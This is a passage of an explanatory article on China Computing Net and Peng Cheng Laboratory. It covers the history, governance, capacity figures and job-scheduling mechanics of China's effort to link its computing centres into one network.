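# China Computing Net: Peng Cheng Laboratory and the linking of China's computing centres

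## What is China Computing Net?

China Computing Net (C2NET) is a plan to link computing centres across China so that anyone with a computing job can send it to whichever centre has suitable free capacity. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, announced it in 2022. The plan covers supercomputing centres, which do scientific calculation, and "intelligent computing centres", the Chinese term for data centres built around AI chips. The article *中国算力网* (the network's Chinese name) describes infrastructure that would connect computers of different makes at high speed and schedule their tasks as one system. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, described the idea in *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a report on the Xinhua news agency's website (新华网), as joining centres scattered around the country with a fast network and using them as needed.

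The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018. Its large computing system, Cloud Brain, has helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The US Commerce Department has put the laboratory on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, because the department believes the laboratory's work probably supports the Chinese military.

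The idea behind C2NET goes back to at least 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in a lecture at MIT that computing be sold as a utility, with customers paying for what they used. *Information Superbahn*, a Chinese proposal for a worldwide network of this kind, concedes that six decades of work on shared and cloud computing have not fully delivered it. The term "computing power network" dates only from 2019. *Computing Power Network*, a survey by Sun, Lei and colleagues (2022), defines it as a network where computing resources "can be perceived, allocated and scheduled intelligently". Much of the survey covers small machines close to the user, such as servers at phone masts and computers in cars, while C2NET applies the same idea to some of the largest machines in China.

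### Five names that reports confuse

Chinese officials and journalists use several similar names, sometimes interchangeably:

- China Computing Net (C2NET) is Peng Cheng Laboratory's own plan and network.
- The national integrated computing network is the state programme, under China's planning and data authorities, to make the country's computing capacity visible and schedulable as one system.
- Eastern Data, Western Computing is the programme, launched in 2022, that steers data centres to eight national hubs and moves suitable work from east to west.
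- The National Supercomputing Internet (SCNet) is a service platform through which users reach computing capacity and software from many suppliers.
- The China Computing Power Platform is the industry ministry's system for monitoring capacity, with an online shop for computing services attached.

SCNet has its own backers. 超算互联网联合体's *超算互联网白皮书* (2024), a white paper from the consortium building SCNet, describes it as a commercial venture guided by the science and industry ministries. China Daily (2024) called it the country's first national-level platform to connect all parts of the computing industry. 林 (2026) reported in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* that more than 200 suppliers had listed over 2,000 products in the shop on the industry ministry's own platform.

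Some of the confusion comes from the government. A 2023 policy has both Eastern Data, Western Computing and the national integrated computing network in its title. The industry ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划*, a plan for interconnection that cites this policy, adds another name, the "computing internet", which is to take shape by 2028. Journalists add to the confusion. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) calls SCNet the "national supercomputing network". A data-centre operator near Chengdu told 新华网 that it had joined a "China Computing Net (West)" scheduling platform.

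The programmes also share hardware. SCNet's core node in Zhengzhou sells computing under its own name and is part of the scheduling system of the national integrated computing network. Adding the programmes' totals together could therefore count the same chips more than once.

### How far the electricity comparison holds

Official accounts of the network nearly always compare it to the electricity grid. *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026), from state television's main news programme, Xinwen Lianbo, raises the question of how computing can become as accessible as water and electricity. Gao Wen made the economic case in *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), a report in the Communist Party's newspaper, 人民日报. He said that when a place generates more power than it needs, the plant sells the surplus over the grid, and that a computing network should work the same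 way.

The case for building the network is sound. Demand for computing is concentrated in eastern China, where data centres are expensive to build, while the west has more capacity than local customers can use. Demand also peaks at different times in different industries, so two customers whose busy hours do not overlap can share machines that each would otherwise have to buy. Power grids save money in much the same way, by pooling their customers.

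Comparing the network to a power grid is misleading as a description of how it operates. Electricity is interchangeable, so a kettle works the same whether the current came from coal or wind. A computing network "doesn't move or schedule abstract 'computing power'", as People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains. It moves data and tasks, which the receiving machine must be able to run, and a program written for one maker's chips may not run on another's without extra work. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told the newspaper that where a task should go depends on the type of chip it requires, its urgency and the customer's budget. The network is more like a group of workshops that take in one another's orders, since each has its own tools and some orders fit only some workshops.

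In *国内外算力网与电力网、通信网建设及运营模式比较研究*, the policy researchers 景, 张 and 李 compared computing networks with power and telecommunications networks and concluded that China cannot simply copy how those older networks are built and run. They give three reasons: computing resources can be stored, tasks can be moved to another place or time, and the industry has not settled on common standards. The first reason is debatable, because computing time that goes unused is lost. But computing jobs can wait, whereas most demand for electricity has to be met at once.

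Some companies are trying to supply the missing common unit. In *九章云极董事长方磊：从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺*, 王 and 杨 (2026) interviewed Fang Lei, chairman of DataCanvas, a cloud company that sells computing in a unit modelled on the kilowatt-hour. One unit is an hour of computing at 312 trillion operations a second, and it costs 18 yuan. That speed matches the rated speed of a single Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. A unit like this makes bills easier to compare, but it doesn't allow the same program to run on different chips.

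### Three levels of connection

A report that a centre has "joined the network" can mean any of three things: monitoring, scheduling or co-training. They differ enormously in difficulty.

A monitored centre reports which chips it has and how busy they are. The reports are small enough for any ordinary internet link, and the owner gives up only information. Deng Qing, who works on the network at Peng Cheng Laboratory, told People's Daily that monitoring serves as the network's "eyes" and has to come before efficient scheduling. Nobody can send work to free chips without knowing where they are. But a centre can count as monitored without ever having run a job for an outsider.

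Scheduling means deciding which centre runs which job, and when. The whole job runs at one centre, so distance hardly matters between the job's arrival and the return of the results. 人民日报 describes an animation studio in the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area that sends its rendering work to the Gui'an data centres in Guizhou, hundreds of kilometres inland. Such an arrangement requires a distant centre that accepts outside customers, software that runs on its chips, a way to send it the data, and a way to bill for the work.

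Co-training means training one AI model at two or more centres at the same time. The centres must exchange intermediate results throughout the job, which may last weeks. *数算融合网络技术发展研究* (刘, 汪 and colleagues, 2025) recommends large-scale collaboration on computing to overcome the limits of any single site. Co-training is the most demanding form of such collaboration, and the only one of the three levels at which separate centres would act as one larger computer.

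Progress with monitoring is therefore weak evidence of progress with co-training. For example, the industry ministry's platform has brought the platforms of all 31 provinces into its monitoring system, but 林 lists putting unified scheduling into practice among the next steps.

### Training, inference and distance

The distance between chips matters more for training than for inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often many billions of them, over a long series of steps through the training data. For a large model, thousands of chips share each step and must combine their results. Developers therefore train in a cluster, meaning many chips in one place joined by a fast internal network. Inference means using a finished model to answer requests. Each request needs only one chip or a small group and does not depend on other users' requests, so an operator can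 spread inference over many sites that do not need to communicate with each other.

Bandwidth and latency both matter for a link between sites. Bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second. Sending 100 terabytes takes about 22 hours at 10 gigabits a second and a little over two hours at 100 gigabits a second. Latency is how long a signal takes to cross the link, and spending more cannot reduce it below a minimum set by distance. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so it takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. Gui'an is some 900 kilometres from Shenzhen in a straight line, so a signal takes at least 4.5 milliseconds each way, or 9 for the round trip. Real cables take longer routes, and the equipment along the way adds more delay.

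The rule is useful for checking published figures. China Mobile's Hubei branch gives a latency of 10 milliseconds between Wuhan and the eight national hubs. One of those hubs, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, is about 1,100 kilometres from Wuhan. A round trip over that distance takes 11 milliseconds even along a straight fibre, so the company's figure must be for one direction.

Such delays are trivial for most users. A hospital in Hubei that sends CT scans to an AI diagnostic system gets a first assessment in a little under 10 seconds, so a few more milliseconds would make no difference. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, told People's Daily that remote surgery needs the equivalent of an emergency lane, whereas training large models can wait in line. A whole training job can indeed start an hour late at a centre a thousand kilometres away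 with little harm.

It is not true of the traffic between the chips inside that job. Suppose two sites 900 kilometres apart must wait for one 9-millisecond round trip each time they exchange results. They lose about a thousandth of their time if they exchange once every ten seconds, but nine-tenths of it if they exchange after every millisecond of calculation. Both figures leave out the time needed to send the data over the link, which for a large model can be far longer than the delay. The prospects for co-training therefore depend on how rarely the sites can exchange results, and how little they can send each time, without spoiling the model.

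### Units, and what they leave out

Chinese reports give computing capacity in PFLOPS and EFLOPS. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second, and one EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS. Totals for AI computing count FP16 operations, meaning arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, which is precise enough for much AI work. For instance, 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports 1.45 million PFLOPS (FP16) under monitoring, or 1,450 EFLOPS.

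Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 1 PFLOPS in dense FP16. ("Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication; Nvidia also quotes a figure twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros.) One EFLOPS is therefore the combined peak speed of about 1,000 H100s, and 1,450 EFLOPS is that of about 1.45 million. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because one EFLOPS could also come from about 3,200 chips with the speed of an A100, which would be harder to keep working together.

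Supercomputer rankings also can't meaningfully be added to FP16 totals, because they use 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more circuitry per operation. TOP500 (2026) ranks LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, first in the world with 2.198 EFLOPS on Linpack, a test that involves solving a huge set of linear equations. On HPCG, a test closer to many scientific simulations, it reaches 22 PFLOPS, according to 央视新闻's *TOP500、HPCG双榜第一！“灵晟”蝉联全球超算榜首* (2026). That is the best HPCG result in the world, but only one per cent of LineShine's Linpack speed, because processors running HPCG spend much more of their time waiting for data from memory.

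AI training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so it is much closer to Linpack than to HPCG. Linpack scores are measured on a whole machine running a program, whereas totals for AI centres generally just add up the makers' ratings for each chip. Actual jobs lose time when chips wait for memory or for one another, and when hardware fails. Failures matter enough that the industry ministry's *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, a list of technologies for companies to develop by 2026, includes a target that a system of 10,000 chips should train stably for at least 30 days, with at least 95 per cent of the time spent on effective training.

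Chips also spend hours with no job to run. Fang Lei told 王 and 杨 that, apart from the developers of foundation models, most customers struggle to use more than 20 per cent of their GPU capacity on a single line of business. Fang's company charges by use, so it profits from this argument, and the figure is an executive's estimate rather than a survey result. If the figure is even roughly right, idle time wastes more of these customers' capacity than any technical inefficiency does, and scheduling could recover some of it without co-training.

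## How did a laboratory project become part of a national network, and who runs it?

China's first efforts to share machines between computing centres involved supercomputers, and the science ministry led them. During the 13th Five-Year Plan (2016–2020), the ministry planned closer links between the national supercomputing centres, building on an older system called the China National Grid. This history comes from 今日热点网's *2026算力网发展大会9月即将在京启幕* (2026), an advertisement for an industry conference co-hosted by Peng Cheng Laboratory, but most of its chronology consists of published policies whose dates anyone can check.

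AI computing came into the plans in 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan that started work on a "national public computing platform", meant to connect facilities and share their capacity. The notice traces the concept of China Computing Net to this platform, but the actual history was probably less direct, since Peng Cheng Laboratory did not exist until 2018.

The supercomputing work continued separately. In September 2020 the government added a "supercomputing grid" to its programme of new infrastructure, and in October 2021 the science ministry began assembling the consortium behind the National Supercomputing Internet (SCNet). SCNet and C2NET developed under the same ministry, which partly explains why they are easy to confuse.

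The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, launched Eastern Data, Western Computing in February 2022 with the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the energy administration. These agencies were deciding where data centres should go. The science ministry had separately asked Peng Cheng Laboratory to lead the early planning on how those centres might pass work to one another, which was still a research question.

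### The first phase in 2022

The laboratory already had a large machine to build a network around. In September 2020, Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported that the laboratory and Huawei were installing Cloud Brain II in a Shenzhen industrial park and hoped it would reach 1,000 PFLOPS. The laboratory published its research plan for C2NET in May 2022, and the network's first phase went online in June.

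C2NET launched at a Huawei conference for partners and developers. According to SHINE's *Interconnected national AI computing network debuts* (2022), the network joined AI data centres and supercomputing facilities in nine cities, including Beijing, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Its users were mainly research organisations and industrial firms. Mei Jianping, a deputy head of the science ministry's High-Tech Department, spoke at the event, and the ministry presented C2NET as the prototype for a future national network.

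The usual figures for this first phase are more than 20 public intelligent computing centres and 2,300 PFLOPS, with Cloud Brain as the core node. These figures deserve some caution because they come from 今日热点网's notice, which appeared four years after the event and promotes a conference that the laboratory co-hosts. SHINE's report from the time lists the nine cities but gives no total capacity. The two accounts can both be true, because one city may have several centres, but SHINE's report doesn't confirm the later figures.

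If the figures are right and Cloud Brain II had reached its planned 1,000 PFLOPS, it supplied more than two-fifths of the first phase's total computing power. The other centres would then have averaged at most 65 PFLOPS each, about the peak speed of 65 Nvidia H100s. The whole first phase would equal about a thousandth of the AI computing capacity that the industry ministry counted in China in June 2026.

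The first phase was also easier to build than the full plan because it used one maker's chips. SHINE describes a network that ran on Huawei's processors, the Ascend for AI and the Kunpeng for general computing, so a program that worked at one centre had a good chance of working at the next. The laboratory could show that jobs could move between cities without first having to make them run on different makers' chips.

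Wuhan's supercomputing centre joined C2NET in August 2022 while still in its "final launching stage", so a centre could count as connected before it was fully open. ijiwei, a news site that covers the chip industry, reported that the centre would start with 50 PFLOPS and eventually provide 200. Feng Dan, a computer scientist at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, called the connection a big step forward for Eastern Data, Western Computing, although Wuhan lies outside that programme's eight hubs.

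By the end of that year the laboratory was a recognised contributor to the national effort. In December Gao Wen spoke at a computing conference about the difficulties of building a national network. Trivium China's *Light speed as a service* (2022), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, credited the laboratory with some of the key research behind the project.

### The planning authorities take over

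C2NET was still a research project backed by the science ministry. That changed in December 2023, when the NDRC, the National Data Administration, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the energy administration issued a policy on building a national integrated computing network. The science ministry, which had supported both C2NET and SCNet, was not among the issuing bodies.

A reorganisation of the central government earlier in 2023 helps to explain this. It created the National Data Administration under the NDRC and gave the new body the NDRC's job of planning the layout of digital infrastructure. It also moved responsibility for high-tech industrial policy from the science ministry to the industry ministry. The science ministry had raised the idea of a national network, but it no longer had the powers to carry it through when the idea was ready to become policy.

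The laboratory adapted to its new patrons. The abstract of *中国算力网* describes C2NET as started under national strategies such as Eastern Data, Western Computing and "Digital China". This is just possible, since the hubs programme started three months before the laboratory published its plan. But the abstract leaves out the science ministry and the 2017 platform, which 今日热点网's notice puts at the start. C2NET looks much more like a research project that a later national programme absorbed than a product of that programme.

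A laboratory also lacks things that a national network needs, such as long-distance fibre, sales staff and a large base of paying customers. China Telecom has all three. In April 2025 its cloud company, Tianyi Cloud, set up a joint computing-network laboratory with Peng Cheng at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou. 天翼云's *中国电信天翼云携手鹏城实验室成立算力网实验室助推科技强国建设* (2025), the company's announcement, assigns basic research to Peng Cheng and industrial use and marketing to Tianyi. It names no product, budget or deadline, so it is evidence of little beyond the alliance itself.

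The premier sets priorities for the year in a report to the legislature each spring. In 2024 the premier promised a national integrated computing system, and in 2025 a better distribution of computing resources. In November 2025, a conference held under Peng Cheng's guidance presented an implementation plan for C2NET. In the 2026 report, the premier promised stronger monitoring and scheduling of computing.

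### The network in 2026

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) gave the network a firmer place in national policy. 人民日报's *全国一体化算力网怎么建* (2026) reports that the plan's outline calls for deeper work on Eastern Data, Western Computing and for a national integrated computing network. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, placed the network among "six networks" of infrastructure, alongside the power grid, water supply, communications, underground pipes and logistics.

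This status brings money. Guo Mingjun heads the computing economy division at the State Information Centre, a research body under the NDRC. Guo told People's Daily that building the network would add four trillion yuan of direct investment during the plan period, in areas that include monitoring, scheduling and very large AI clusters. The forecast comes from within the planning system, and most of the sum would presumably pay for buildings and machines that China would want even without the network. Still, the prospect of investment on this scale gives every ministry, province and telecom company a reason to want a part in the programme.

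In late August the National Data Administration announced that 20-odd "scheduling bodies", organisations that take in jobs and send them to computing centres, had joined its test platform for monitoring and scheduling. One of them, SCNet, joined at the invitation of the administration's department for digital infrastructure, according to 钛媒体's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026). Its tasks in the trial include building and running a scheduling platform, connecting it to the monitoring system and drafting technical standards. SCNet brings together more than 250,000 GPU cards and 3.5 million processor cores, so the state programme gained a large supplier that had developed outside it.

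The State Council discussed the network at its executive meeting on 11 September. It called computing networks a basic support for the development of AI and asked for orderly construction, work on key technologies and a system with several levels. The industry ministry's annual computing conference opened the same day in Langfang, near Beijing. The ministry announced there that its own China Computing Power Platform now monitored capacity nationwide. Only ten provinces had connected to it a year earlier. Lin also reports that "one network" for the whole country had basically taken shape.

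Two specialists at the conference were more cautious. When a reporter asked whether the network was now complete, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compared it to Meituan, China's big food-delivery app. Wu said in 每日经济新闻's *建设算力调度平台，就像提供一个“美团”* (2026) that launching the app did not bring in every restaurant, because someone still had to sign them up. Fibre already connects the hubs, but Wu thought the real test was whether they could work together when some centres were overloaded and others idle.

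Xia Zhongmou, chief architect at the chip company Taichu, was blunter, telling the newspaper that the idea had been around for years, progress had been slow and the work had missed its targets. Data centres were linked by cable but operated independently. Xia thought this was changing, because some centres now run short of capacity while others have idle machines, and companies want cheaper computing. A chip designer gains from almost any expansion of computing, so Xia's optimism about demand should be treated with more caution than the criticism.

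The first part of Cloud Brain III, Peng Cheng Laboratory's newest machine, went into trial operation in mid-October, when Shenzhen hosted the World Computing Network Conference for the second time. 睿思网's *“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026) describes it as a future core node of China Computing Net, one of several. In 2022 Cloud Brain was *the* core node. The laboratory's machine has grown a great deal since then, but other owners' machines have grown too.

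Later that month Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reported that the central authorities' new guidelines on economic development also included building the national network. On 20 November officials from both main authorities spoke at the World Computing Conference in Changsha. *2026世界计算大会发布中国算力发展十大趋势* (王昊昊, 2026) reported that Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, talked about tokens, the small units of text that language models process. The administration will draw up standards for measuring and billing for them. Gao Dongsheng, the industry ministry's chief economist, talked about chips, software and complete machines.

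The two speeches suggest a sensible division of labour, in which the ministry looks after the equipment and the administration looks after what it produces. The standards for tokens may become a source of influence. If customers across China come to pay for AI by the token, the body that defines how to count tokens will have a say in every centre's business without running any of them.

### Peng Cheng's several roles

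Peng Cheng Laboratory wrote the original plan for C2NET and hosts the National Data Administration's monitoring and scheduling platform. It also owns Cloud Brain, which supplies computing to the network as one of its nodes. It helps draft standards and is trying to found an international alliance. These roles bring different interests. For example, a node owner's interest in finding customers for its machine can conflict with a scheduling host's duty to be impartial about which machine gets a job.

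Peng Cheng hosts the platform, but the platform belongs to the state programme, and the administration decides whom to invite. Reports on the new members in August, in 第一财经 and 钛媒体, credit the administration and do not mention the laboratory. Peng Cheng supplies the site and much of the expertise, which gives it influence over how the platform works but no authority over the centres connected to it.

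The World Computing Network Alliance is at an early stage. In July 2026 the laboratory's representatives promoted it at a United Nations AI summit in Geneva and described progress in setting it up. 朱 (2026) reported in *鹏城实验室成果亮相2026国际电信联盟全球峰会* that the laboratory wanted overseas universities and institutes to join and was seeking a greater say in international standards. The laboratory's three exhibits were a prototype 6G base station, a translation system and an AI tool for financial regulators. It presented the computing network to potential partners as a proposal, with no working version for visitors to try. A few weeks later 今日热点网's notice already listed the alliance among the conference's supporting organisers.

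The laboratory's best-documented achievement is its computer, Cloud Brain. In July it won a first prize in the national awards for scientific and technological progress, as 南方网's *“鹏城云脑”获国家科技进步奖一等奖* (2026) reported. The prize is good evidence that the laboratory can build a large computer, but it has little bearing on whether the laboratory can make other organisations' computers work together.

Peng Cheng Laboratory largely reports on its own progress. In July 2026 its director, Gao Wen, told a conference in Shanghai that the first of the three stages in the laboratory's plan for C2NET, bringing computing resources together, was 70 per cent complete. The figure was based on the share of China's AI computing capacity under monitoring, and the laboratory hosts the monitoring platform.

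Other official figures put the share below 70 per cent. At a press conference later that month, officials said that 1.4 million PFLOPS of capacity was connected to the test platform, out of a national total of 2.4 million, according to 王云杉 (2026), in *已有140万PFLOPS智能算力接入全国一体化算力网试验验证平台*. That is 58 per cent. The industry ministry's lower national total for the end of June would raise the share to 64 per cent. The speaker may have rounded up generously, or the report of the speech may contain an error, since DoNews's *高文院士详解中国算力网三阶段发展路径* (2026) is a summary that the site labels as machine-generated. The official figures support the claim that most capacity is now under monitoring, but not the figure of 70 per cent.

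The definition also makes the project look further along than it is, because it counts monitoring, the easiest level of connection, as one of three full stages. Gao's own timetable is more cautious than the headline figure, allowing another five years for the second stage, in which the network would direct tasks automatically, and more than a decade for the third.

### Who owns which platform

At least two national systems now monitor China's computing capacity, and several more organisations run platforms that send jobs to computing centres.

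| Body | What it runs | What its influence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration, under the NDRC | The test platform for monitoring and scheduling | National policy on digital infrastructure |
| Industry ministry | The China Computing Power Platform and a system of regional interconnection nodes | Regulation of telecoms and the electronics industry |
| Science ministry | No national monitoring platform; it guides SCNet jointly with the industry ministry | Research programmes |
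| Telecom operators | Their own scheduling platforms, such as China Telecom's Xirang | Ownership of fibre, data centres and customer accounts |
| Provinces | Provincial platforms | Local planning and investment |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | C2NET and Cloud Brain | Technical expertise and its place as host of the test platform |

The two national monitoring systems are the clearest case of overlap. Within about two weeks in August and September 2026, the data administration announced new members for its platform and the industry ministry announced nationwide coverage for its own. Both agencies describe their work as contributing to the same national integrated computing network. The September announcements do not specify how the two systems relate, or whether a centre that reports to one must also report to the other.

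The two authorities seem to be counting much the same machines. The industry ministry put national AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June, and 王昊昊 gives 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September. Steady growth between those dates would put the total at a little over 2,300 EFLOPS in late July. The figure given at that time, at the press conference for the data administration's big data expo, was 2,400. The difference of three or four per cent is small for a fast-growing industry. The duplication mostly burdens the centres, which may have to connect to two systems, and outsiders trying to work out which system an official is talking about.

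The authorities also plan around different sets of locations. The NDRC and the data administration work with eight hubs, ten data-centre clusters and three areas for coordinating computing with electricity. The industry ministry has approved 17 regional interconnection nodes, according to 央视新闻. Hebei province both belongs to the hub for Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei and has a regional node under the ministry's scheme, which it opened at September's conference. Langfang, the Hebei city that hosted the conference, has about 200 EFLOPS of capacity, nearly a tenth of the national total. It may be unclear to a company with a data centre there which of the two authorities it should deal with.

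The telecom operators are both partners and competitors of these platforms. Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) describes its scheduler, Xirang, as able to schedule work across different suppliers, chip designs and regions, which is very close to what C2NET was meant to do. The company has shown Xirang sending an AI training job from east to west through Beijing's interconnection platform. This was a single job demonstrated by the seller, so it doesn't show that the service runs routinely. But it used a city's platform and a telecom company's scheduler, neither of which belongs to Peng Cheng.

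SCNet's main site in Zhengzhou also serves the state programme. Ma (2026) reported in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* that the computer maker Sugon started up a cluster of 60,000 AI processors there in April 2026. By September the cluster had 100,000, according to 人民日报. Sugon, the science ministry and the data administration therefore all have a stake in it.

### Who can give orders to whom

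The Politburo and the State Council outrank all these bodies and could settle any dispute between them. So far they have set directions, such as the six networks, but have not decided who will run the system.

Below that level, nobody has general command. Under the rules of Chinese government, bodies of equal rank can't issue binding orders to one another. The industry ministry, the NDRC and the provinces all have the same rank, and the National Data Administration ranks slightly below them. This is why the important policies carry several signatures. The December 2023 document had five, and it could bind the industry ministry because the ministry had signed it.

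Provincial departments answer first to their provincial governments and also take guidance from the ministries in Beijing. The central government owns the telecom operators, and the industry ministry regulates them. Peng Cheng is a research institute, so it has no authority over other organisations.

None of this gives a scheduler in Shenzhen or Beijing the right to make a centre in Gansu take a job. The computing network has no equivalent of the power grid's chain of dispatchers. Under regulations from 1993, power stations have to carry out those dispatchers' instructions. Zhang Huawei of China Mobile told People's Daily that people still have to work out in practice how to schedule computing, whether there will be a single scheduling body, and how the participants will divide the proceeds. Zhang works for one of the companies that would do the scheduling, so these comments are a good indication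 that the rules did not exist in September 2026.

Wu Hequan said that planners have in mind one national platform, one for each province and perhaps some for particular lines of business. Each would show customers what is available, how busy it is and what it costs, and the customers would choose. Such a marketplace needs much less authority than a grid dispatcher has. Xiao Hongwei, who runs a policy simulation laboratory at the State Information Centre, also argued that the government could not build the network alone and should set standards and rules, leaving much of the rest to companies.

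A marketplace suits owners with spare capacity. It helps planners less when capacity is short, because a centre with well-paying customers nearby has no reason to accept a distant user's job. The state could then press the telecom operators to accept such jobs, since it owns them and chooses their chairmen. A private cloud company, or a city that borrowed money to build its centre, would consider what the job pays before accepting it.

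## How does the network match a job to a computing centre?

A centre that agrees to take outside work must receive it in a form its machines can run. The public can access C2NET through OpenI, a website for AI developers that Peng Cheng Laboratory hosts. Developers store code and datasets there, much as on GitHub, and can also send programs from the site to a computing centre. One of the available clusters is named C2Net, so OpenI does connect to the network.

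OpenI suits small users. Its ready-made C2Net examples each use a single chip, and several train a program to recognise handwritten digits, a standard exercise for beginners. The documentation is still useful evidence because it describes a service that people use, while most official accounts describe aims. The abstract of *中国算力网*, for instance, gives nationwide on-demand scheduling as a goal but doesn't explain how it would work.

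Sun and colleagues divide a computing power network into six layers. The bottom layer consists of the machines and cables. The next four present different machines as one pool, report how busy they are, assign each job to a location, and offer computing to users as a service. The sixth layer manages the others. OpenI's guides explain what the user sees and which chips are available much better than how the middle layers choose a centre.

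### Filling in the form

A user starts a training job on OpenI by filling in a web form. In OpenI's walkthrough for training image-recognition models, the user picks a cluster, a type of chip, a version of the AI software, the program file to run, a dataset, and a machine with one or eight chips. The walkthrough uses OpenI's own cluster, but a C2Net job needs much the same details.

The choice of chip matters most, because it rules out every centre that doesn't have that chip. C2NET's first phase ran only on Huawei processors. OpenI's C2Net menu has since included Nvidia's V100 and chips from the Chinese makers Cambricon, Enflame and Iluvatar, as well as Huawei's Ascend 910. These chips are incompatible, and each option comes with its own software environment. C2NET leaves it to users to make their programs work in the one they choose.

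China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud, called CTyun in English, asks its customers for less technical detail. According to the guide to its scheduling platform, the customer chooses one of seven kinds of model, such as computer vision or language processing, and enters the size of the training data in gigabytes. The platform uses these answers and the customer's choice of software to recommend hardware, which the customer can change.

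This is easier for a newcomer, but the key fields don't include the size of the model. Training a model with ten times as many internal numbers on the same data takes roughly ten times as much calculation. So the recommendation can only be a starting point, and a customer with a large model still needs to know what to ask for.

### Keeping track of what is free

A scheduler needs a register of centres before it can choose between them. For example, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026), a call for partners from Shanghai's data bureau and telecoms regulator, requires suppliers to report the type and amount of their computing capacity, connect to the city's platforms and promise a stable service, normally for at least a year. Only organisations established in Shanghai can apply, so a national register has to combine many local ones or be compiled separately.

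Each entry also needs a name that every platform recognises. The industry ministry's *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, a plan for its interconnection nodes, gives computing resources identifiers and provides a service for looking them up, much as the internet's naming system finds the machine behind a web address. If all the platforms used the same identifiers, a planner could also tell when two lists included the same chips.

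The register then needs regular updates from the centres. *算力监控平台建设技术规范* (2026), a draft monitoring standard from an e-commerce association in Guangxi, lists what a monitoring platform should collect: the load on the chips, the state of each job, the length of the queue, and the delay and spare bandwidth on the network. The draft carries little authority, and the English title on its cover, "Clinical Auxiliary Examination Management Specifications", is evidently left over from another document. But the list is sensible and covers most of the information a scheduler would need.

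The draft calls for the main readings at least once a minute. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the interface specification for Xiamen's city platform, provides for daily reports. Daily figures are enough for a government that wants to know how much capacity a city has, but they are much less useful for placing a job, because a centre with 500 free chips at midnight may have none by morning.

Frequent and detailed measurement also adds overhead. *算力网：新基建背景下的分布式系统* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2024) records a workshop where Xie Gaogang, a network researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, raised this problem. Xie said that the system becomes much more complex as it tracks more kinds of resource, and that the difficulty is measuring accurately without adding too much overhead.

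### Choosing the centre

The C2Net system assigns each job to a centre, and the job's details page has a field for the centre's name. A tester once found that field empty after a GPU job failed within a second. When the tester picked a different hardware specification, the system sent the job to another centre, where it ran.

So automatic placement across centres works, at least for small jobs, but in this case a person had to notice the failure and change the request. A more capable scheduler would have tried another centre by itself.

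The laboratory's researchers, including Gao Wen, proposed such a scheduler, a "brain" for computing networks, in *Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). A group of master servers would collect reports from the centres and job descriptions from users, then send instructions back to the centres. The system would also move services away from failed machines and run a market in computing.

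Hong and colleagues built a prototype that learned by trial and error which machines to use. They tested it with records of real workloads from Microsoft's Azure cloud and reported that it used the machines efficiently and missed few service targets. The prototype managed small functions that start when a user calls them. Finding several hundred matching chips for a week is a very different task, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work for large AI training jobs.

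The paper, written a year after C2NET's launch, said that China still urgently needed a flexible way to schedule its different kinds of computing. The industry ministry evidently agreed, because its list of technologies to develop by 2026, *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, includes a system for arranging tasks across regions and different types of chip.

Progress since then has been uneven. In January 2026 CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, reported in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* that computing power in other regions or under other owners was still hard to find, dispatch and use well. It said existing efforts, including C2NET, had produced separate local networks for particular industries and regions. CAICT was making the case for the ministry's own "computing internet", so it had a reason to stress the gaps, but its criticism is consistent with what Hong and colleagues had written three years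 earlier.

Matching jobs to centres is difficult partly because there are too many combinations to check one by one. There are about 10²⁶ ways to assign 20 jobs to 20 centres. *Survey on Wise Scheduling in Computing Power Network* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds that conditions keep changing, constraints rule out many of the combinations, and goals conflict. For example, the cheapest centre may be the slowest. The paper recommends a loop of planning, scheduling and execution, so that the scheduler can revise its plans as jobs run.

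Schedulers therefore use methods that find a good assignment, though not necessarily the best one. *Two-Layer Evolutionary Scheduling for Machine Learning Jobs in Multi-Cluster Environments* (2026) describes a method of this kind, which starts with many possible assignments, keeps the better ones and varies them. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the China Securities Journal that matching workloads to computing was a very complex optimisation problem, because the scheduler also has to consider how far the data are from the chips and what storage each stage needs. Tang advised companies to keep making better use of the computing they already have.

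### Who makes the decision

A computing network can have one scheduler choose the centre for each job, spread that choice among many schedulers, or split it between levels. The arrangement determines how much information each part of the network needs.

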